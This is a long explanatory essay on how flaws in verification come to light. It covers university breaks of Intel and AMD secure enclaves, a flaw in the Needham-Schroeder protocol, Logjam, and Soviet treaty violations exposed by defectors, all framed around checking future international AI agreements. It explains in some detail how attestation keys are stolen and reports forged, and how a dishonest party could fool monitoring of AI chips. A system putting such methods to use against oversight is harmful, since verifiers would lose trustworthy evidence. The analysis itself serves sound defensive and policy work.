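# Who discovers verification failures: academic researchers, defectors and intelligence services

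## What counts as a verification failure and how one becomes known

Verification means checking that a party to an agreement does what it promised. Governments check compliance with arms control treaties using inspectors, satellites and spies. Engineers check remote computers using cryptography and security features inside chips. In the past few years, several research groups have proposed using both kinds of method to check a future international agreement on artificial intelligence. Any of these checks can fail. University researchers have made public most of the known flaws in secure hardware and cryptographic protocols. Secret breaches of arms control treaties have mostly come out through dissidents, intelligence services and defectors, people who leave a state or its secret programme and tell others about it.

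In October 2025, six researchers, most of them at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, published an attack on the protected areas inside Intel and AMD server processors. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from machines that still counted as fully trusted.

In late October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad research institute, defected to Britain. Hoffman (2010) recounts in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* that Pasechnik told the British about an enormous germ-weapons programme, hidden behind a civilian cover, that violated a treaty Moscow had signed in 1972.

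### Flaws and violations

People use "verification failure" for two different things, mechanism flaws and violations. A mechanism flaw is a weakness in the device, protocol or procedure that does the checking. A violation is conduct that breaks the agreement, whether or not the violator had to defeat any check to avoid detection.

The 2025 attack exposed a mechanism flaw by showing that the owner of such a machine could cheat, but it gave no evidence that any government had done so. Pasechnik reported a violation, which required no trick against a monitoring device because none was in place. The Biological Weapons Convention had no formal verification arrangements, and CBW Events (2026) notes that it still lacks them. The only substitute was what other governments' intelligence services could find out. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) dates the founding of Biopreparat, which ran much of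 the programme, to 1973 and 1974, so it had operated for about fifteen years when Pasechnik left.

The usual contrast between academics who find hardware flaws and defectors who expose treaty violations compares unlike things, because a published flaw shows that cheating is possible, while a defector reports that it happened. This alone probably explains some of the difference in who makes the discoveries. Anyone can buy a server processor and take it to a laboratory, and Chuang and colleagues got their parts second-hand. A secret weapons institute is guarded and in another country, and most of the people who know what happens inside are involved in the work.

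Sometimes a flaw in the verification procedure and a violation occur together. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, inspected Iraq's declared nuclear facilities every year. Those inspections almost entirely missed an extensive covert weapons programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. Iraq committed the violation, but the procedure was also flawed because it mostly took inspectors to sites that Iraq itself had declared.

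A state can also refuse to let inspectors in. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) borrow terms from computer security, calling the party under scrutiny the prover and the party checking it the verifier. They note that a prover's refusal may leave the verifier with no direct evidence of the forbidden conduct. An agreement can deal with this by making the refusal itself a procedural violation, and the verifier can presume that it hides something worse, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

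### Learning, telling and proving

The date a verification failure "came to light" may be when an outsider learned of it, when somebody told the public, or when somebody proved it. These events can happen on the same day or years apart, and histories that give a single year of "discovery" often leave unclear which one the year refers to.

The dates for the 2025 attack are close together. CyberInsider, a security news site, reported that the researchers notified Intel, AMD and the chip designer Nvidia between April and August 2025, so they knew about the attack by April at the latest. The public learned of it in late October. Proof came at the same time, because the researchers had used the stolen keys to pass checks they should have failed, and another laboratory could build the same equipment and repeat the attack.

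The gap between an outsider's knowledge and anything like proof was much longer in the Soviet case, at about two and a half years. British intelligence learned the essentials from Pasechnik in late 1989 and quietly shared them with Washington. The public had heard American accusations about an anthrax outbreak in 1979, which Moscow denied, but had no confirmation until the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the weapons work in April 1992. The British press did not print Pasechnik's name until 23 January 1993, when *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (Urban, 1993) published an interview with him.

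One reason for the difference is that other people can check a demonstration for themselves. Even when a defector is sincere and well placed, the listener still has to find documents, visit a site or wait for a confession to confirm the testimony. Another reason is that governments may expose the people and techniques behind their intelligence if they publish it, whereas academics get no credit for findings they keep secret.

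The order can also change, because the public may hear an accusation well before anyone proves it, or hear a false one that is never proved.

### What an enclave promises

A company that rents computers from a cloud provider puts its data on machines it does not control. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a processor meant to prevent even the machine's owner from reading or altering the code and data inside it. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* page lists uses including confidential cryptocurrency transactions, training proprietary AI models and protecting encrypted chats.

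Remote attestation is meant to show the customer that a distant machine has a working enclave and that the right program is running in it. The chip produces a short digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded, adds some facts about itself, and signs the result. The customer checks the signature against certificates that trace back to the chip's maker. If the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches the expected program, the customer sends the data.

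Attestation depends on the attestation key, the secret number that makes the signature. The key should never leave the protected hardware. Anyone who extracts it can sign false statements that the customer cannot distinguish from real ones, so key theft is worse than a leak of one customer's data. The Hacker News (2025) described such a theft in its account of WireTap, an earlier attack by researchers from the same two universities. Chuang and colleagues used the keys from the later attack to run work on graphics processors with no enclave protection while still passing Nvidia's attestation check.

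*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses chips that would report their own location to a verifier, and identifies the chip's private key as the main security problem. A treaty violator that extracted the key could make a chip appear to be somewhere it was not.

Whether a weakness counts as a flaw depends on what the device was supposed to withstand. Intel's notice of 28 October, *TEE.fail* (2025), keeps to the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. This position is coherent for ordinary cloud computing, where customers rely on the data centre's operator to keep intruders away from the hardware. Under a treaty, however, the operator may be the prover or answer to it, and the verifier does not trust the prover. An attack that the maker does not promise to resist can therefore still disqualify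 the chip as a treaty instrument.

### Telling the maker first

Researchers who find a flaw like this usually practise coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the product's maker first and publish after an agreed delay. The delay gives the maker time to prepare a fix before attackers can read about the flaw. SecurityWeek reported that the WireTap team told Intel and the affected services months before going public. Intel publishes an address for encrypted reports and thanked all six TEE.fail researchers by name.

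The delay before publication does not always lead to a repair. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. In such cases, publication is mainly a warning to users, who can move their work to a data centre they trust or stop relying on the feature.

Governments sometimes raise complaints privately too. On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors did so with the Soviet government over its germ-weapons programme. Unlike a chipmaker, which knows that the paper will come out even if it stalls, the Soviet government faced no publication deadline, and Hoffman's documents show that its officials spent part of that summer drafting denials.

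### What inspectors may look at

Treaty inspections require consent, which comes with detailed limits. Under the IAEA's standard agreement with states, the best-developed example, inspectors concentrate on declared nuclear material and take measurements at certain "strategic points" in a facility, where instruments can follow the flow of material. Under the US version of these rules, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), routine inspectors may verify the material, the facility's as-built design, and the operator's records.

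Inspectors seldom arrive by surprise. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) quotes the standard agreement, which requires at least 24 hours' notice for some routine inspections and a week for the others. The state may send its own representatives with the inspectors, provided they do not delay or impede them. For special inspections, the agency only has to give notice as promptly as possible. Under the American rules, these inspections can extend to additional places if the Commission finds that access necessary.

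The failure in Iraq led member states to adopt a Model Additional Protocol in 1997, which individual states can accept voluntarily. It gives inspectors more information and wider access, so that they can look for undeclared activities as well as count declared material. The host still keeps some control through "managed access". US regulations in the eCFR, the online federal code, let hosts remove sensitive papers from offices and cover displays and equipment, but they must then make every reasonable effort to help inspectors reach their aims some other way. The United States, a nuclear-armed state that accepted its protocol for different reasons from most states, also excludes activities of direct national security significance, according to NTI (2021), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks.

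Confidentiality affects what the public hears as well as what inspectors see. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, the agency may publish even summarised information about a state's safeguarded material only if its Board decides to and the states directly concerned agree. If inspectors find signs of a violation, the agency's main recourse is to report the matter to the UN Security Council. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work.

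### How states might check an AI agreement

Baker and colleagues consider rules on projects that use thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. Developers and cloud companies would declare which large clusters of chips they own and what they run on them. The verifier would have to check that the declarations are true, that the declared work obeys the rules, and that nobody has left out a cluster or a large use of one. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks, each of which could in principle be sufficient without the others.

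| Layer | How it would work | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips run only approved system software and sign records of the work they do | Technology |
| Network taps | Separate devices log a sample of the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Technology |
| Analog sensors | Meters record signs of activity such as power draw, and trusted computers re-run samples of the declared work to see whether the totals add up | Technology |
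| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations to the verifier through confidential channels | People |
| Interviews | The verifier questions staff, who may give a violation away through inconsistent answers | People |
| National intelligence | States collect their own evidence, with or without the prover's cooperation | People, in part |

Three of the six are technical and three depend on people, though intelligence services, at the bottom of the table, do some of both. They use human intelligence, which is secret information from people, but they also intercept signals and break into computers. Whistleblowers are insiders who report wrongdoing. Unlike defectors, they don't have to leave, and in this scheme the prover would have agreed in advance to let them talk.

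Other researchers classify the subject differently. *How to Catch a GPU*, a July 2026 comparison, sorts the policies in eight proposals for AI agreements. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) groups ten methods by whose permission they require, so whistleblowers and satellites both count as methods a country can use without the suspect's approval. That grouping is useful for negotiators, but the split between technology and people is more informative about who discovers failures, because its two halves resemble the two histories. Outside researchers can attack a chip feature or a sensor if they can get hold of one, while a secret that staff are keeping has to come from the staff or from someone spying on them.

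The halves overlap when a government secretly attacks the chip layer, because the attack is both a mechanism flaw that outside researchers might find and a secret that an insider could give away. The government would need people to find or design the weakness, tamper with the hardware, or slip an altered design into a factory. Baker and colleagues argue that each of these people could disclose or leak the scheme, as could everyone working on the forbidden AI project. For comparison, OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credited 287 contributors.

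## University researchers and the breaking of secure enclaves, 2018 to 2026

On 3 January 2018, researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium told Intel that they could read the contents of its secure enclaves. A second group, with members at the Technion in Israel, the universities of Michigan and Adelaide, and the Australian research agency CSIRO, found the same flaw independently and reported it on 23 January, while Intel was still keeping the first report confidential. The two groups published together that August. *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin et al., 2018) showed that an attacker could read everything an enclave held in memory.

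Foreshadow worked against Software Guard Extensions (SGX), the enclave feature in Intel's PC processors. To save time, a modern processor starts on some instructions before it has checked whether the program may run them. If the check fails, the processor discards the results, but an attacker can measure the traces they leave in its cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. The attack needed no physical access and no bug in the program inside the enclave. Control of the operating system could greatly improve an attacker's chances, and SGX was supposed to withstand even attackers with that control.

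Intel supplies a small enclave that signs attestation statements. The researchers extracted its attestation keys and used them to convince a remote party that a genuine enclave was running, when the code was really running outside SGX and under their control. To protect users' privacy, Intel had designed the signatures so that nobody could link them to a particular processor. One compromised machine was therefore enough to cast doubt on all the others, because a verifier could not single out statements signed with a stolen key.

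Intel responded by updating its microcode, the low-level instructions it can change after selling a chip. While investigating, its engineers found two related flaws that affected operating systems and cloud servers. An outsider knew about Foreshadow by 3 January at the latest, about seven months before the public got the news and the proof together.

### Three attacks on the memory bus

Some of the researchers behind Foreshadow also worked on the attacks of autumn 2025. Jo Van Bulck of KU Leuven worked on Battering RAM, and Daniel Genkin, now at Georgia Tech, worked on WireTap and TEE.fail.

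By then the makers had moved enclaves from PCs to cloud servers. Intel's newer Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The cloud company runs the hypervisor, the software that manages these virtual machines, but the protection is meant to hold even if the hypervisor is hostile.

A server keeps most of its working data in memory modules outside the processor, and the data travels between the two over wires called the memory bus. The processor encrypts protected data before sending it out, so a person who taps the bus sees only the encrypted form, called ciphertext. All three attacks used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket.

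In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) had already tapped the memory bus of an SGX machine and worked out from the addresses which parts of memory a program was using. But such work looked expensive. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment, which they call vastly overestimated.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
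|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Led from KU Leuven | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Georgia Tech, Purdue and a small company, van Schaik, LLC |
| Made public | Around 1 October 2025 | Around 1 October 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Memory generation | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the current one |
| Equipment | Custom interposer, under $50 | Interposer and signal recorder, about $1,000 | Interposer and second-hand signal recorder, under $1,000 |
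| Access needed | Limited access to the motherboard, plus control of the server's software | Access to the memory modules, plus control of the server's software | Access to the memory modules, plus control of the server's software |
| What the team obtained | Ability to read, corrupt and replay protected memory on Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Attestation keys from Intel SGX | Attestation keys for Intel SGX and TDX; signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |

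Battering RAM interferes with traffic on the memory bus, which WireTap and TEE.fail only observe. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Battering RAM's inventors as saying that a switch turns the interposer malicious, after which it silently redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. In 2024, KU Leuven researchers had helped develop BadRAM, an attack that made two addresses lead to the same piece of memory, and the makers responded with software fixes. AMD's check looks for such duplicates when the machine starts, so an interposer that turns malicious only after start-up gets past it.

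WireTap and Battering RAM were another near-simultaneous discovery. The American and European teams worked independently and published within days of each other, according to Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure*. Both attacks targeted DDR4 memory and, on Intel's side, third-generation Xeon processors, so owners of newer servers could hope they were safe. About four weeks later, TEE.fail extended WireTap's approach to DDR5 and, according to Intel's notice, to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6.

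### Equal data, equal ciphertext

All three attacks exploit the same property of the memory encryption. The processor computes each ciphertext C from a secret key K, the memory address a and the data P:

C = E(K, a, P)

The ciphertext depends only on the data, its address and the key, so writing the same data to the same address under the same key puts the same ciphertext on the bus. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption. The PC version of SGX avoided it by also mixing in a value that changed with every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that the makers dropped this value to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

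A toy example with invented ciphertexts shows how a watcher can exploit this. Suppose a program processes a secret number two bits at a time, so each step uses the value 0, 1, 2 or 3, and always writes that value to the same address. The watcher has already seen the program handle all four values in a known order and has recorded the ciphertext that crossed the bus for each.

| Value | Ciphertext seen |
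|---|---|
| 0 | 7F |
| 1 | C2 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 3 | A8 |

When the program uses its secret, the watcher sees 19, 7F, A8, 19 and looks these up in the table to get 2, 0, 3, 2. In binary that is 10 00 11 10, so the secret number is 142. The watcher found it without learning K or breaking the cipher. If the encryption had included a value that changed on every write, the same four steps might have produced 4B, 5D, E0, 33. None of these would match the table, and the two 2s would look different from each other.

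TEE.fail used data crossing the memory bus to attack the program that signs Intel's attestation statements. Such programs commonly build a lookup table and read one row for each small piece of a secret number. Programmers already make the running time independent of the secret, but that doesn't protect it if the rows cross the bus in a recognisable form.

The secret number here is a one-time value, k, that the program picks for each signature. Knowing it is enough to get the permanent key. In the standard elliptic-curve signature scheme, a signature consists of two numbers, r and s, where

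s = (h + r·d) / k (mod n)

Here h is a fingerprint of the signed message, d is the permanent private key and n is a public constant. An observer who has the message and its signature lacks only k and d, and one who learns k can calculate d = (s·k − h) / r (mod n). Chuang and colleagues needed to watch only one signing operation.

Deterministic encryption also lets an attacker replay old data. In the toy example, 19 at that address always decrypts to 2. An attacker who saves the 19 and puts it back later makes the processor read 2, whatever the program last wrote there. The Battering RAM team used replay in this way, which is why the WireTap researchers, as quoted by The Hacker News, described WireTap as focusing on confidentiality and Battering RAM as focusing on integrity.

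AMD has closed part of the gap with its newest processors, which stop the hypervisor from seeing ciphertext. But they don't stop someone from reading it with a probe on the bus, and the TEE.fail team extracted signing keys from a virtual machine on one of these processors. Fixing this requires a different encryption engine in the chip, and Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for one.

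### What a stolen attestation key is worth

TEE.fail showed most clearly what a thief can do with an attestation key. Attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on one Intel-signed enclave, which holds a key that certifies other keys. The team extracted that key from a machine that Intel's checks rated fully up to date. They then created and certified their own attestation keys, which let them sign any report they liked.

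The team also used the forged reports to get unprotected work past the attestation check on Nvidia's graphics processors, which have their own enclave mode. A customer who rents one with a protected virtual machine needs evidence about both the Intel processor and the Nvidia one. The team forged the Intel evidence and presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They did this against dstack, a software kit for running applications inside TDX, and broke two applications built with it, one of them a chat interface for a language model.

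A leak can also spread beyond one machine. Participants in the Secret Network, a blockchain, all share one master key, so the TEE.fail team could read everything on the network after breaking into a single enclave. For a verifier, though, forgery matters more than leaks, because a prover gains little by stealing its own data from an enclave.

### The makers' reply

AMD took the same position on TEE.fail as Intel. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that physical attacks are out of scope and that the company plans no mitigations. Arm gave a similar answer about its own enclave design when the Battering RAM team contacted it, according to Red Hot Cyber.

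The best defence of excluding physical attacks comes from Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) in their primer, *AMD SEV-SNP*. They explain that the company hosting a server usually both runs the hypervisor and guards the building. The design guards against abuse of the hypervisor but trusts the company not to tamper with running machines. They think the 2025 attacks confirm that the makers were right to exclude physical attacks, since the attacks show what happens when that trust is misplaced. For a bank renting servers from a large cloud company, a rogue administrator at a keyboard is a more likely threat than a company-wide plot to solder probes onto memory modules.

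Critics reply that customers buy enclaves so that they don't have to trust the host. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that enclaves should protect against physical access. Researchers used to expect this too. Lee and colleagues understood the standard SGX threat model to mean that only the processor package and the program are trusted, so they considered an attacker tapping the bus to be within its scope.

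The makers' argument also has a gap even in the ordinary cloud case, because an attacker doesn't have to get into the guarded data centre. Standard attestation shows that a chip is genuine but not where it is, so he can buy a server, extract its key at home, and pose as a machine in the data centre. Chuang and colleagues found blockchain services that let anyone join from anywhere with only an attestation.

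Several proposals would close this gap by certifying who holds a machine. In Sakurai's proposal, the organisation that runs a server signs a certificate for its processor's unique identity number, and the customer compares that number with the one in the attestation. This works even against stolen keys, because Intel's certificates now tie each key to the chip it came from, which they did not do in 2018. Intel has a similar scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsements.

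None of this helps when the owner is the party being checked, because the attestation is then reliable only if the owner is honest, which is what the verifier wants to find out. An ownership certificate does not help either, since it confirms that the machine is held by the one party with a motive to attack it. Sakurai's design explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines.

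A verifier could respond by keeping the servers in a building that it or a neutral party guards. That might work, but most of the security would then come from the guards. The alternative is a chip that stays secure even when its owner attacks it, and none of the server enclaves described here meets that standard. Proposals to use enclaves on AI systems can have the same weakness. For example, *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting properties of large generative models, puts memory interposers and the physical swapping of graphics processors out of scope.

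### Newer results, from 2026

In September 2026 physical attacks on DDR5 servers became cheaper and harder to notice. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google built an interposer from $159 of parts, not counting labour and development (*DDRop*, 2026). It runs at full DDR5 speed and takes minutes to install. The TEE.fail equipment had to slow the memory down, which an observer might notice.

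DDRop does not read anything. It makes the memory module discard a write without the processor finding out, so that old data stays in place. The encryption cannot reveal this because it has no way of showing whether data is current. By dropping the right writes on an Intel TDX server, the team gained access to memory that should have been off limits, and used it in two ways:

- They switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, which allowed them to copy out its contents. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working. Afterwards they restored the original data, and the victim's attestation still looked normal.
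- They started a virtual machine of their own with a backdoor in it, and replaced the recorded fingerprint of its software with that of a legitimate program. The processor then signed a valid report containing the false fingerprint.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) points out that the debug attack works only in TDX's default mode, and a stronger optional mode blocks it. The forged fingerprint works in both modes. This is a problem for verification because a dishonest owner would want to misreport its own software and has little reason to spy on a neighbour.

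Other teams broke enclaves in 2026 using software alone, so the makers cannot dismiss their results as physical attacks. XCA's *Mior* (September 2026) describes an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. When the server starts, AMD's security processor sets up the tables that protect memory. The attackers reroute the processor's reads and writes to a device they control, so its checks pass while the real tables stay uninitialised. A hostile hypervisor can then read protected memory or forge attestation reports.

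A result from May goes deeper into AMD's attestation. AMD gives each version of its security firmware a different signing key, so that a thief who breaks old firmware cannot impersonate new firmware. The chip starts from a root seed and hashes it repeatedly, meaning that it applies a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse:

seed(i − 1) = Hash(seed(i))

The highest firmware version gets the seed nearest the root, and older versions get seeds further down the chain. Someone with an older seed can't compute the newer ones, but someone with the root can compute them all. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root from EPYC Milan, the first AMD server processors with SEV-SNP, and could then forge reports for any firmware version.

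Shen and Qin began with a flaw that AMD had acknowledged in a 2021 bulletin without giving technical details. They reverse-engineered it, gained control of the old firmware, and found that AMD had protected the fuses holding the root seed against reading but not properly against writing. AMD replied that it saw no need to act on the seed extraction because the extraction depended on a previously disclosed vulnerability. This reply is hard to accept, because AMD introduced versioned keys so that a break in old firmware would not endanger newer versions. Shen and Qin demonstrated the extraction only on Milan, which leaves open whether later generations are safe from it.

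Intel's TDX had software problems too. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) lists five vulnerabilities, the worst of which let a hypervisor take over a protected virtual machine completely. Intel distributed the fixes between September and December 2025, before the planned disclosure on 10 February 2026. *TDXRay* (2026) describes a software attack that a hostile cloud operator could mount. The researchers notified Intel in November 2025, along with companies that publicly rely on enclaves for private AI services, including Apple, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *SKYFALL*, which will appear at a security conference in 2027, describes another software attack that recovers protected data from inside AMD processors.

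A customer may not be connected to the intended enclave, even if that enclave is sound. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a group led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found a way to divert an attested connection to a compromised machine. The group tried seven methods of tying the attestation to the connection, and none stopped the attack.

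Tom's Hardware reported in October 2026 that Intel plans to retire SGX in favour of TDX (*Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*). TEE.fail and DDRop both work against TDX, so the change alone will not remove the vulnerability to physical attacks.

### Why academics find these flaws

The most basic reason is that the chips are on sale. Shen and Qin worked on an AMD EPYC 7413 and a commercial motherboard. A researcher who owns the machine can open it, crash it and start again as often as necessary without anyone's permission. A dishonest prover would have the same freedom, so academic attacks imitate the real threat fairly well.

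Universities reward this work. Foreshadow appeared at USENIX Security, TEE.fail at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, and DDRop and Mior at ACM CCS, all leading security conferences. Students can earn degrees with it. Wilke, who also worked on BadRAM, earned a doctorate at Lübeck with *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* (2025). Governments fund some of the work too. Foreshadow's funders included DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and Israel's cyber bureau.

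Publishing is also customary and, for researchers testing their own equipment, generally lawful. The makers cooperate, though not always quickly. The Battering RAM team told Intel about its attack in January 2025 and published about eight months later. Shen and Qin, who work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution, reported their firmware attack to AMD on 6 January 2026 and agreed not to publish until 12 May. In this case at least, they followed the same custom as researchers in Belgium and Georgia.

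Companies also find flaws in secure enclaves. Google and AMD jointly audited AMD's security firmware before SEV-SNP came out and found several vulnerabilities, and one of DDRop's inventors works at Google. Cloud providers have their own reasons to look for them, but academics have more freedom to publish a flaw that the maker will not fix, and their careers depend on publishing.

The incentives explain who publishes flaws, but not necessarily who finds them. A group that kept an interposer attack secret would leave no trace in the literature. Foreshadow, and then WireTap and Battering RAM, show that two teams can reach similar results at nearly the same time. But the teams read the same papers and build on the same earlier attacks, and these cases are too few to establish how often outsiders find a flaw that somebody is keeping secret.

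### Use outside the laboratory

Nobody appears to have publicly documented the use of Foreshadow or the interposer attacks against a real target, but this is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Van Bulck and colleagues warned in 2018 that Foreshadow leaves no traces in typical log files, and that an attacker who controls the operating system could probably erase any that did appear. In the DDRop attack, the victim kept running and its attestation status did not change.

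Detection is harder still if the owner is the attacker. A cloud company might find a strange circuit board during maintenance and report it, but an owner who installed the board himself has no reason to tell anyone, and the remote verifier sees only valid signatures. De Meulemeester and colleagues list other ways an attacker could get at a server: through a rogue technician, by tampering with it during delivery, or through a government that compels the operator to give access.

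The main reason no case has surfaced may be that many potential attackers probably have easier options, such as stealing a password. That reason would not apply to a state that had to fool an attestation check on its own machines. It would already have the servers and technicians, and DDRop's circuit designs have been available to download from the researchers' public code repository since September 2026.

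## Flaws in security protocols found by public analysis

A security protocol is a fixed sequence of messages that computers use to confirm each other's identity or agree on a secret key. Remote attestation needs one to carry its signed statements. Breaking a protocol may take only pencil and paper, whereas breaking an enclave takes a server and, for some attacks, a circuit board. Protocol designs are usually public, so anyone can study them without asking permission. Even so, a serious flaw in one very short and famous protocol went undiscovered for 17 years.

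### Three messages and a missing name

Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, proposed several ways for two users of a network to confirm each other's identity. One of them uses public-key encryption, in which each user has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a secret key that is needed to decrypt it. This protocol has seven messages, but four of them only fetch public keys from a server. If Alice wants to talk to Bob, the other three are:

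1. Alice → Bob: {Na, Alice} for Bob
2. Bob → Alice: {Na, Nb} for Alice
3. Alice → Bob: {Nb} for Bob

The braces mark what the sender encrypts with the named person's public key. Na and Nb are nonces, random numbers that Alice and Bob generate for this one session. Only Bob can read Na in message 1, so Alice concludes that the reply comes from Bob. Only Alice can read Nb in message 2, so Bob concludes that he is talking to Alice.

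Bob's conclusion doesn't follow, because Alice might pass Nb to someone else. *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) showed how a dishonest user, here called Ivan, can get her to do so.

| Step | Message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice → Ivan: {Na, Alice} for Ivan | Alice starts an ordinary session with Ivan, who learns Na |
| 2 | Ivan, posing as Alice → Bob: {Na, Alice} for Bob | Bob thinks Alice is contacting him |
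| 3 | Bob → Alice, but Ivan intercepts it: {Na, Nb} for Alice | Ivan has Bob's reply but can't read it |
| 4 | Ivan → Alice: the same {Na, Nb} for Alice | Alice takes it for Ivan's own reply |
| 5 | Alice → Ivan: {Nb} for Ivan | Ivan learns Nb |
| 6 | Ivan, posing as Alice → Bob: {Nb} for Bob | Bob accepts Ivan as Alice |

If Bob is a bank that accepts the two nonces as proof of identity in later messages, Ivan can tell it to move £1,000 from Alice's account to his own without breaking the encryption.

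Lowe's repair adds one field, the responder's name, to message 2:

2. Bob → Alice: {Bob, Na, Nb} for Alice

When Ivan forwards this version in step 4, Alice finds Bob's name where she expects Ivan's, and she stops.

### Why the flaw lasted

Elsewhere in the same paper, Needham and Schroeder recognised the danger of omitting a name from another of their protocols. They explain that the server's reply has to name the intended recipient, because otherwise an intruder could trick Alice into talking to the wrong person. They also assumed an intruder with a computer on every communication path, who could alter, copy and replay messages. Lowe made explicit that the intruder might also be an ordinary user of the network whom Alice is willing to talk to. A state under verification would be in much the same position as Ivan, because it would be a recognised participant with valid keys of its own.

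The 1978 paper ended with a warning that such protocols are prone to "extremely subtle errors" and a call for methods to check them. In 1981 Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco pointed out a different weakness: an intruder could replay old public keys whose secret counterparts had leaked. Burrows (1990) and two colleagues, including Needham, analysed the protocol in *A Logic of Authentication*, using a formal logic of what each party is entitled to believe. They also noticed the problem with old keys, but otherwise concluded that Alice and Bob would each end up with a secret that the other believed only the two of them knew. Lowe later called this an incorrect proof.

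The mistake seems to have arisen in translating the protocol into the logic. The method replaces each real message with an idealised version that spells out its meaning. In the idealised version of message 2, Bob tells Alice that Nb is a secret between Alice and Bob. The real message does not name Bob, so the analysis added the information whose absence makes the attack possible.

In the same paper, Burrows and his colleagues described a similar attack on X.509, a draft international standard. An intruder gets Alice to start a session with him and uses her answer to fool Bob. The researchers suggested adding Bob's name to the last message as one remedy, but they did not apply the idea to the protocol they had analysed a few pages earlier.

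### How a model checker finds the attack

A model checker is a program that works through the possible behaviours of a small system and reports any that breaks a stated rule. Lowe's 1996 paper *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* describes how a model checker called FDR finds the attack in his 1995 paper, which doesn't mention such a program.

Lowe wrote formal descriptions of Alice, Bob and an intruder. The intruder could intercept any message, decrypt those meant for him, make new ones from nonces he knew, and replay ones he couldn't read. The rule was that Bob may accept a session with Alice only if she has begun one with him. FDR found that the six-step attack above broke this rule. It also confirmed that the intruder could not impersonate Bob to Alice in the same way. Such tests typically took less than two minutes.

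FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol, but it had checked a system with only one Alice and one Bob, each limited to a single session. Lowe therefore proved by hand that an attack on a network of any size would imply an attack on this small one. One of the proof's assumptions about the encryption is that an intruder can't cut an encrypted message into usable pieces. Lowe pointed out that a common way of encrypting long messages can violate this assumption.

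The journal received Lowe's first paper on 20 June 1995, and the protocol library kept by LSV, a French computer science laboratory, dates its publication to November. Lowe, an outsider, therefore knew of the flaw by June, and the public learned of it and its proof together about five months later. As with the enclave flaws, a government codebreaker could have found this one earlier and kept it secret.

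### One prime shared by many servers

Exploiting Logjam, a flaw made public in 2015, takes a lot of computing power, so it is possible to estimate who could do it. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues studied Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a method two computers use to agree on a secret key while others listen. The two sides, Alice and Bob, use the same public prime number p and base g. Alice picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, the remainder when gᵃ is divided by p. Bob picks a secret number b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret number, and both get gᵃᵇ mod p.

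An eavesdropper who wants the key has to work back from gᵃ mod p to a, a problem called the discrete logarithm. With a tiny prime this is easy. Suppose p is 11 and g is 2, and the eavesdropper draws up a table in advance:

| Secret number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number sent | 2 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

Alice sends 8 and Bob sends 6. The eavesdropper looks up 8 in the table, finds that Alice's secret is 3, and calculates 6³ mod 11 = 7, which is the shared key. The same table works against everyone else who uses 11 and 2, however often they change their secret numbers.

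A complete table of logarithms for a prime used in practice would be too large to build. Most of the work in the number field sieve, the best known method, goes into building a smaller database of logarithms from which an attacker can calculate others fairly quickly. The database depends only on the prime, so an attacker can build it once and use it against every server that shares that prime.

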